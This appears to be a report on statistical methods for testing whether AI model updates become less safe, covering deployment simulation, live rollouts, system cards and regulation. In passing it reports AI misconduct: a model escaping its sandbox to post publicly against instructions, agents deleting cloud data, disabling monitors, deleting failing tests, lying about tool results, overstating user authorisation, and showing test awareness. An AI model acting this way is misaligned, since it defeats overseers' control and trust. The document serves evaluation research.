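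Besides choosing fewer tasks, evaluators can shorten each agent run. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) predicts how a run will end and stops it once the prediction is confident enough. It uses two classifiers, one for success and one for failure, trained on more than 21,000 runs by other agents on the same benchmarks. The classifiers use the agent's actions so far, the text of its work and, where available, the reference solution. For example, an agent that keeps trying the same edit and getting the same error will probably fail.

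The table shows results at the thresholds Shi and colleagues recommend, always for an agent not in the training data. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, they also excluded either every agent with the same underlying model or every agent with the same scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). Toolathlon tests the use of many software tools.

| Benchmark | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
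|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new model | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

The agents' ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Predictions of success were much less reliable than predictions of failure. With a new scaffold on TerminalBench, only 69% of the runs that the method stopped and counted as successes would have succeeded.

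Errors of one or two points matter little for ranking agents whose scores are far apart, but they are larger than the half-point rise in the running example. More runs don't reduce these errors, which may also differ between versions if an update changes how an agent works.

An agent can also misbehave after the task's outcome is clear. An agent that is stuck on a failing test may be about to delete the test, and one that has finished may go on to do something nobody asked for. Stopping either run early could miss behaviour that the safety test is meant to detect. If the developer only counts whether a harmful act occurs, it can safely stop a run once the act has happened, but for a behaviour that appears in 1% of runs this saves less than 1% of the compute.

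Early stopping fits tests of dangerous capabilities somewhat better, because those tests measure whether the agent completes the task. A cautious version would stop only the runs that seem likely to fail. Even then, 3.4% of the Toolathlon runs that the failure classifier stopped would have succeeded. If a model can carry out an attack in only 1% of attempts, losing a few of those successes could change the conclusion.

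### Dropping weak candidates

Successive halving saves runs when a developer has many candidates. The developer spends the same amount testing each one, drops the worse half, and repeats with the rest until the money runs out or one candidate is left. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, replayed this on stored results for 34 agent runs on 48 software problems. Successive halving reached their target at 6.6% of the cost of testing every candidate on every problem.

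The target, making a good choice 80% of the time, was fairly easy to meet. A choice counted as good if its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best affordable candidate, and with only 48 problems, 40% of all pairs were not significantly different. With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving picked the most accurate affordable candidate 60.5% of the time, and its choices were on average 1.4 points less accurate than the best. With very small budgets, it could drop candidates without testing them. The 6.6% figure also assumes that the tester knows the cost of each run beforehand. When Srinivasan and Menzies removed that assumption, the method was cheapest on four of seven benchmarks instead of cheapest or tied on all seven.

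Ranking methods identify the best candidate, but a release decision depends on whether that candidate is safe enough. If all 32 checkpoints are unsafe, the best one is still unsafe, and it will also look safer than it is. For example, if all 32 have a harmful-response rate of 1% and the developer tests each with 500 runs, there is a 73% chance that at least one of them produces no more than one harmful response, a measured rate of 0.2% or less.

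Before the safety decision, a developer can use successive halving to reduce 32 checkpoints to one or two, then give those a full test on new items. Ranking errors during halving may lower the quality of the checkpoints selected, but they don't weaken the final test.

### Statistical models that share information

A plain average treats each item separately. NIST's report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the items and the AI models together. In a simple case,

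ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model + easiness of the item

where p is the probability of a correct answer and the items' easiness follows a bell curve. The inputs are the separate results for each item, preferably from several models and several runs. The outputs are each model's estimated accuracy, with a confidence interval, and each item's difficulty.

NIST compared a mixed model with simple averages on 22 language models and three benchmarks. When estimating accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, the mixed model gave about the same estimates but narrower intervals. Because interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a method that makes intervals 10% narrower can match the original width with about 19% fewer runs.

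The model also shows where extra runs would help. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. Compared with the logic problems, their answers to each table problem were more consistent between runs, but their scores varied more from problem to problem. A developer would therefore gain more from adding new problems to the table set and from repeating runs on the logic set.

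The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. In the simple model above, a change in ability shifts every item in the same direction. This assumption fails if an update makes an AI model safer in English but less safe in Turkish. The developer can add a term for each language, but must first anticipate that the effect might differ by language. For rare behaviours, most items show no failures at all, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. NIST notes that these models provide ways to check some of their assumptions.

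Hierarchical Bayesian models estimate rates for related groups, such as topics, languages or versions, together. They assume that the rates come from a common distribution, and pull each estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where there are few runs. Suppose most topics have a harmful-response rate of about 1%, and the statistical model gives that rate the same weight as 200 runs with 2 harmful responses. A topic with 8 harmful responses in 200 runs then gets an estimate of 10 in 400, or 2.5%, instead of 4%. This reduces the average error across topics when most of them are alike, but it understates the harmful-response rate in the one topic that an update has made worse.

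### Borrowing from the previous version

A developer can also count the old version's runs as partial evidence about the new one. If the old version gave x_old harmful responses in n_old runs, and the developer gives each of those runs a weight w between 0 and 1, the estimate for the new version is

(x_new + w × x_old + 1) / (n_new + w × n_old + 2)

The 1 and the 2 come from a flat prior. The developer treats the versions as identical with a weight of 1 and ignores the old version's results with a weight of 0.

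Suppose the old version gave 37 harmful responses in 3,700 runs, and an update then tripled the true rate to 3%. The developer runs the new version only 500 times, relying on the old record for the rest, and sees 15 harmful responses.

| Weight of old runs | Estimated rate | Probability that the rate is above 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 95% |
| 0 | 3.2% | 99.5% |

If the prior were given full weight, the developer would conclude that the new version is probably fine. The 95% interval would run from 0.9% to 1.6%, which excludes the true rate. At a steady 3%, the calculation would need nearly 1,200 new runs to give even odds that the rate was above 1.5%. Without the prior, the 500 new runs would have been enough to reveal the problem.

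A weight of 0.1 does much less damage, but it also saves at most 370 runs. A hierarchical model can set the weight based on how much earlier updates changed the rate. But after a long series of harmless updates, it will give earlier data a large weight and so be slow to detect the first harmful update.

A better prior allows for a sudden change. The developer might give a 90% probability to the old rate still applying and 10% to a new rate anywhere between 0% and 10%. After 15 harmful responses in 500 runs, the probability of a change rises from 10% to 82%. If the result is close to the old rate, the calculation relies on the old data almost as much as before. The developer should fix such a prior before the test and also report the result without it. For a severe harm, it seems wiser to use old data only to plan the test and to base the decision on new runs.

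### Clean runs after a fix

Carrying evidence over is especially difficult when a test has found a failure and the developer has fixed it. Littlewood and Wright studied this for the reactor protection system, which had to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (situations that require a shutdown). Testing it on 4,603 demands without a failure gives 99% confidence that it meets this requirement. If the system failed during the test, the engineers would have to fix the fault and test again. The regulator proposed repeating the same test, with no credit for earlier successes.

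That sounds strict, but it ignores the bad news. A system that fails exactly once in 1,000 demands passes 1% of the time, so if the fixes never improved it, it would still have an even chance of passing within 69 attempts. Littlewood and Wright therefore count the failures as well as the successes. With a flat prior, j failures in N demands make the probability of each possible failure rate p proportional to

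p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j)

They choose N so that 99% of this probability lies below 1 in 1,000. Their second rule requires a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed, which takes the same number of clean demands at the start. (The Bayesian calculation needs one demand fewer than the classical 4,603.)

| Failures so far | Total demands, limit on the rate | Total demands, prediction of no failures |
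|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the first rule, a system that fails on the 1,000th demand needs another 5,635 clean demands after repair. If it fails on the last demand of the original test, it needs only 2,033 more, so a late failure makes the next test shorter than the first. Under the second rule, each new test is longer than the one before, and the test after a first failure requires at least 4,627 clean demands.

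Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule for safety-critical systems, partly because users can't tell from a limit on the failure rate how likely the system is to get through a period of use without failing. The second rule also does better by the classical standard. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the fix changes nothing, allowing one repair and retest raises the chance of wrongly passing from 1% to 1.6% under the first rule, but only to about 1.05% under the second.

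Both rules assume that a fix does not make the system worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that they have no model for a fix that makes it worse. The assumption is even weaker for a language model, since fine-tuning can have unrelated side effects.

After fixing a first failure, a developer can discard the clean runs from before the fix but still count the failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% then takes 472 new clean runs instead of 299. Meeting the reactor requirement takes 6,634 instead of 4,602. These runs should use new items, because a fix inflates the score on the old ones.

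## Using real conversations before and after release

A developer with many users can draw new test items from the requests people send its current model every day. These requests cover more subjects than any purpose-built set, in the same proportions as real use. But the people who send them may not want a company to study their requests, and a developer that waits for live results from a new version exposes some users to it before those results arrive.

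### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses this traffic before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to the live service.
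3. Search these responses with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

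For GPT-5.4, researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. They registered a first set of forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts in April. The main results use the April forecasts, which were finished after the release but before the researchers looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

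A developer first wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tested how well the simulation and OpenAI's usual test predicted this for nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, making 27 comparisons. The usual test is a set of hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 comparisons the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right in 12 of these, while the hard prompts got it right in 7. In the other 14, where the changes were smaller, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, which is little better than guessing.

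The difference between 12 and 7 comes from five cases in which only the simulation was right. Three of these concern extremist content, where no version failed on any of the hard prompts, so the prompts could not show a direction of change. This is a real weakness of a small fixed test, but the three cases share the same cause and should not be counted as independent evidence of it.

The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, which forecasts that each rate will stay the same as in the last version. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study does not show that the simulation forecasts better overall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all releases. Repeating GPT-5.2's rates would have given about the same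 median error for GPT-5.4.

The simple forecast does well partly because many of GPT-5.4's rates were similar to GPT-5.2's, but it can never predict a change. The simulation was closer than the simple forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know beforehand which behaviours will change that much, and some of the simulation's errors were large. The table shows the rates of five of the behaviours per 100,000 responses.

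| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row shows the method's best result, which would have given OpenAI warning before release that lying about tools was about to triple. Its worst failure, in the last row, was on calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

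Chance does not explain an error of that size. At the actual rate, 200,000 replays would contain about 70 cases, but the forecast implied three or four. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the result with its real behaviour. The model and the conversations were the same, so any large gap had to come from the simulation. They found that most of the largest errors did come from it, because it ran the model through different software from the live service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the software difference, but only forecasts for later releases can show how much that helped.

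### What the sample can rule out

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. To work out how common a new behaviour could be and still be missed, Williams and colleagues assumed that there are at most ten new behaviours and that the auditor always notices one that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Keeping the total risk of missing one at 5% allows a risk of 0.5% for each. The chance of seeing fewer than ten cases falls to 0.5% when the expected count is about 20, which in a sample of 700,000 is a rate of 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000.

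The rule of three would give a limit nearly seven times lower for the same number of clean runs, but only if the auditor recognised every case. Little evidence supports even the assumption about ten cases. The main evidence is that the auditor, applied afterwards to a simulation of GPT-5.1, identified calculator hacking, which was new in that model and fairly common.

A threshold of 1 in 35,000 still allows a lot of harm at ChatGPT's scale. According to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, people send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If the threshold applied to all these messages, a behaviour just below it would occur about 70,000 times a day.

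OpenAI puts the limit for forecasting known behaviours at about 1 in 200,000 messages and recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for anything rarer. As a possible extension, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling. OpenAI already has a tool that could help choose these conversations. LASER, described on its *Research and Releases* page, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find valuable data for safety evaluation.

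### Whether the model can tell, and what happens with tools

Replayed conversations also reduce evaluation awareness. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with about 99% or 100% of each group of traditional tests. GPT-5.2 rarely mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment (0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones). A commenter in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the lower simulated figure to the simulation having fewer tool errors, which make models suspicious.

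Tools are the hardest part to simulate. An agent may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times in one task, and the files and services will have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' outputs. It gives this model the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to some services.

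Williams and colleagues tested the result on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs. With all of it, the judge did so in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a split at least this uneven in Astra's favour would occur in fewer than 1 in 5,000 such tests.

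Bias may therefore be a greater worry here than sampling error. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. The monitor also relies on the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. This could explain the whole difference only if the monitor missed about half of the severe actions by Astra that it would have caught in Sol. That seems unlikely, but missing a smaller share could explain part of the difference.

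### A version for outside researchers

Only the developer has its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared with the participants' consent. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with rates in real use.

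The public data gave weaker but still somewhat useful forecasts. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, which covered three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but hardly enough evidence by itself for a regulator to block an update.

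Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with agents and tools as for other behaviours. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they hardly resemble a long agent task. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for one behaviour, concealing uncertainty.

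Researchers can use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the responses. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This agreement is not strong evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour, because the judge may favour OpenAI's models and both methods may mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts.

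### Comparing versions on live traffic

After release, the developer can use real conversations instead of imitating users. In a gradual rollout, it gives the new version to a small random share of users, compares their conversations with those of users who still have the old version, and increases the share in steps if nothing looks wrong.

As in tests before release, the two versions should run at the same time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this weekly variation came from changes to the system prompt and other adjustments.

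Suppose an update doubles the rate of some harmful response from 1 to 2 per 100,000 messages. With separate samples, a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the developer needs

n = 6.18 × (0.00001 + 0.00002) / 0.00001² ≈ 1.85 million messages per version

No purpose-built test set is nearly that large. The table shows how long it takes to collect 1.85 million messages on the new version, depending on the size of the service and the new version's share of traffic.

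| Messages a day, whole service | 1% on new version | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 million | 18.5 days | 1.9 days | 9 hours |
| 100,000 | 5 years | 6 months | 37 days |

For ChatGPT, the wait is so short that the developer should run the test longer than the formula requires, to cover different times of day and days of the week. A service with 10 million messages a day, a 1% rollout and a two-week update cycle would not finish the test before its next update. A service with 100,000 messages a day could not detect this change in time even if it gave the new version to half its users.

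During the test, users of the new version receive about 37 harmful responses, 18 or 19 more than they would have received from the old one. If the developer had released the update to everyone on ChatGPT, users would have received 50,000 harmful responses a day instead of 25,000. A small rollout therefore prevents most of the harm, as long as the developer waits for the result before expanding it.

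A developer can reduce the number further by using the old version's much larger group. With 99% of users still on the old version, the developer can estimate that version's rate almost exactly and needs only about 0.9 million messages on the new version. This halves the exposure to about 18 harmful responses.

These calculations assume a perfect grader and independent messages. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, false positives outnumber real cases by about 100 to 1 on the old version, and the developer needs about 125 million messages per version instead of 1.85 million. Messages from one person also resemble each other. Panto cites an OpenAI paper reporting that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If everyone sent 26 and the correlation within a person's messages were 0.01, the developer would need about a quarter more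 messages. The developer should assign each user to a single version and calculate the margin of error by user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Live comparison detects only changes in what the developer measures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users, which made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported 500 million active users.

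The update had passed OpenAI's checks, including a live comparison with a small number of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this comparison measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and released it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

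Adding more users to the comparison would not have helped. People often like responses that agree with them, so sycophancy can raise a model's ratings. A test with ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely and made the case for release look stronger. OpenAI had also added the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably strengthened the sycophancy. The live comparison therefore partly measured how well the model had learned to please people.

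OpenAI had tested many of the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. A developer therefore has to test the version it will release, even if each change has already passed separately.

Real use revealed the fault quickly. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when live comparisons look good.

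Adding a metric after each failure protects only against a repeat of that failure. The open-ended search in step 3 of Deployment Simulation is better because the auditor does not need to name the problem in advance. It may still miss a fault that is slight in any one conversation but present in many, since each conversation looks merely friendly. Also reading a few hundred pairs of old and new responses side by side would add little work, and it is close to what the expert testers did.

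### Harms that cannot wait for live data

In the worked case, the new version gave about 37 harmful responses before the developer learned that the rate had doubled. That number is the same however rare the harm is. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 100 million, the developer needs 1.85 billion messages on the new version, and they will again contain about 37 harmful responses. This is acceptable for rude answers, which the developer can stop by restoring the old version, but not for working instructions for a biological weapon, because even one such response may be too many and restoring the old version does not retract instructions already given.

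Stopping at the first serious case would reduce the number of cases from 37 to one, but would not prevent that one. Some harms also can't be seen in the conversation, because the user acts on the answer weeks later and somewhere else. For these, the developer has to rely on tests before release, despite their limits, and on filters and other safeguards that do not depend on the model behaving well.

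A model can cause harm before its public release because developers' staff use it first, often with access to company code and systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. In limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

In one case, staff had asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only on the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for posting results publicly on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then posted its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. The disclosure did little harm, but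 OpenAI could not have reversed a dangerous one.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that checks the whole task instead of each action separately. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitor detected considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the cases it missed to be minor. Because the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, a small set can show that the monitor often works but is not enough to measure its failure rate.

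OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and then restricted its use for a period. OpenAI also monitors all of the model's tool use and alerts people who can stop it. Anthropic's internal monitoring showed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got around safeguards by overstating what the user had authorised.

Monitoring can limit the damage from a single incident, but it is a poor way to compare versions. In simulation, Astra misbehaved severely in 0.063% of tasks. To detect a doubling of that rate in real internal use, a developer would need about 29,000 tasks per version. If the rate had doubled, the new version would take about 37 severe actions on the company's own systems during those tasks. In a simulation with invented tool replies, the same actions would not delete or disclose anything.

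## What developers report and what the rules require when a model changes

Developers publish the results of their pre-release tests in a system card, which Google calls a model card. The card is often the main evidence outsiders have of whether an update made a model less safe.

### How the cards describe a change

Anthropic's system cards compare each model with recent predecessors, often in words rather than numbers. For example, the company reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests "at rates comparable to recent Claude models". The smaller the difference the tests could have detected, the more reassuring this finding is.

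The table shows how often a new version would have to fail for a paired test to have an 80% chance of flagging a decline, if the old version never failed. The test flags a decline at the one-sided 5% level only if the new version fails at least five times. The first three sample sizes are those Anthropic gave for Mythos 5.1. The last is from *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a* describes an automated audit with 2,300 sessions in about 1,150 scenarios, and the table uses the number of scenarios.

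| Test | Items | Smallest detectable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests | 61 | 11% |
| Harmful computer-use tasks | 112 | 6% |
| Election-integrity requests | 300 | 2.2% |
| Automated behavioural audit | 1,150 | 0.6% |

If an update made the model comply with 5% of malicious coding requests, the first test would miss the change about four times in five. Real models already comply with some of these requests, which usually makes the smallest detectable rise larger. Even the audit would probably miss the running example's rise from 1% to 1.5%. With 2,300 independent sessions per version, its power to detect that rise is about 45%.

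Larger changes are practical to detect. *Section 8*, from the same third-party summary, reports a harmless-response rate of 97.84% for Mythos Preview, 1.4 points below that of Claude Opus 4.6. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 900 independent prompts per version.

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for some results, including those on the fixed set of jailbreak prompts in its GPT-6 Astra card. For requests that combine hateful text and images, OpenAI reports a decline that is "not statistically significant" but doesn't give the largest decline consistent with the data. If OpenAI had set a margin for the largest acceptable decline before the test, readers could have judged whether the result was good enough.

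OpenAI also retests older models for each new card, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because prompts, graders and policies change. This is good practice, but the comparison uses the latest version of each older model, not the version released at launch. If a model's harmful-response rate was 1% at launch and later updates raised it to 1.5%, a successor at 1.5% would appear no worse. If OpenAI still had the launch version, including it in the comparison would reveal the increase.

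### Tests that models have nearly mastered

GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), up from 96.23% for its predecessor. An evaluator would need about 8,800 attacks per version to detect a doubling of the new failure rate, from 0.21% to 0.42%. On another test, Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override a developer's instructions, and detecting a doubling of that failure rate would take about 185,000 attacks per version.

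OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models do so well on them. Such tests can no longer show much improvement, but they can still detect a large decline with few attacks. A little over 200 per version would be enough to detect a drop from 99.79% back to 96.23%. Old tests therefore seem worth keeping to detect declines, even when they no longer help to rank new models.

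Google's cards focus more on the change between models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports safety results for a few automated metrics as percentage-point differences from the previous model. It doesn't give the number of prompts, so a reader cannot tell a real change from noise. If the two models' results differed on 4% of prompts, for instance, detecting a 0.2-point change with 80% power would take about 62,000 prompts.

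### Thresholds that leave room for judgement

For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold requiring stronger safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, discusses one such decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic had teams work on difficult biology tasks with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

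Anthropic concluded that the model was still below its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what higher number would have changed the conclusion. The result of 13 out of 16 has a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 96%. More participants would narrow that interval, but this would help only if Anthropic had decided beforehand what percentage would be too high.

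A threshold set in advance does not determine what happens if the developer can later set the result aside. In Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored within the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and its targets are simulated people. Those objections are reasonable, but they also applied before the test. A developer could list such objections beforehand and state what it will do if the score still reaches the threshold.

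### Whether small updates get a published test

Publishing tests of small updates has become more common, at least at OpenAI. Fortune reported that OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. Google told the magazine that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, warned that this could leave out fine-tuned versions, which may behave very differently from the original.

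By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed separate documents for several smaller updates, including two to GPT-6 Luna in October. The tests reported vary between documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health and deception, among other topics. It has a section on jailbreaks over several turns but none on the safety of agents' responses to harmful requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on agents' responses but none on jailbreaks over several turns. Outsiders cannot follow a metric through a series of updates if some documents omit it.

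A model can also change during testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with the separate biological filters switched off. This variant rarely refused test requests for help with evading screening, unlike earlier models in the same configuration. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio received it on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later.

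A few dozen requests would have been enough to show that the model had gone from rarely refusing to always refusing. But the fix also changed the model, so the developer had to decide which other tests to repeat. Variants with all the production safeguards refused throughout, so a tester with access only to the product would have missed the problem.

OpenAI's own tests also found regressions in GPT-6.2. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted when the two models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. Published tests of updates can therefore affect what a company releases, at least when the decline is large enough to detect.

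### What triggers a new assessment in company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework for catastrophic risks that determines when a model needs a thorough assessment. Early versions of these frameworks used numerical triggers based on effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms), while later versions rely more on judgement.

| Company | Early trigger | Later trigger |
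|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements (2024) | A Risk Report every three to six months, with updates in the cards for new models (2026) |
| OpenAI | Twice the effective compute (2023) | A new frontier model, a significant change in deployment, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability (2025) |
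| Google DeepMind | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance (2025) |

The early triggers were easy to check but measured the wrong thing, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal. The later triggers, which are based on capability, are closer to what matters, but a developer cannot know whether a small update brought an unexpected gain in capability without testing it. These triggers therefore work only if every update gets at least a small test with enough statistical power to detect such a gain.

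A capability trigger also misses updates that make a model less safe without making it more capable, such as some compressions and the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Developers may still test such updates under other internal rules.

Anthropic's policy, which is partly based on time, is to "regularly evaluate our models against catastrophic risk thresholds" and publish the findings. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, contains the full argument about risk, and the September card for Mythos 5.1 describes how the new model changes that argument. The card also explains that the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not because a safety score had changed.

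A developer can also rely on an older model's assessment when it releases a new one. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This saves a lot of work and is sensible if the comparison is sound. But "not more capable" is a non-inferiority claim in reverse, so it needs a margin, the largest increase in capability that would still count as negligible.

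### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code. The Code requires companies to do a full risk assessment before they place a model with systemic risk on the market. Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at trigger points they define, for example by elapsed time, training compute or new tools.

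A company must also update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Such changes can include further training, new tools and more computation per answer. The company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process.

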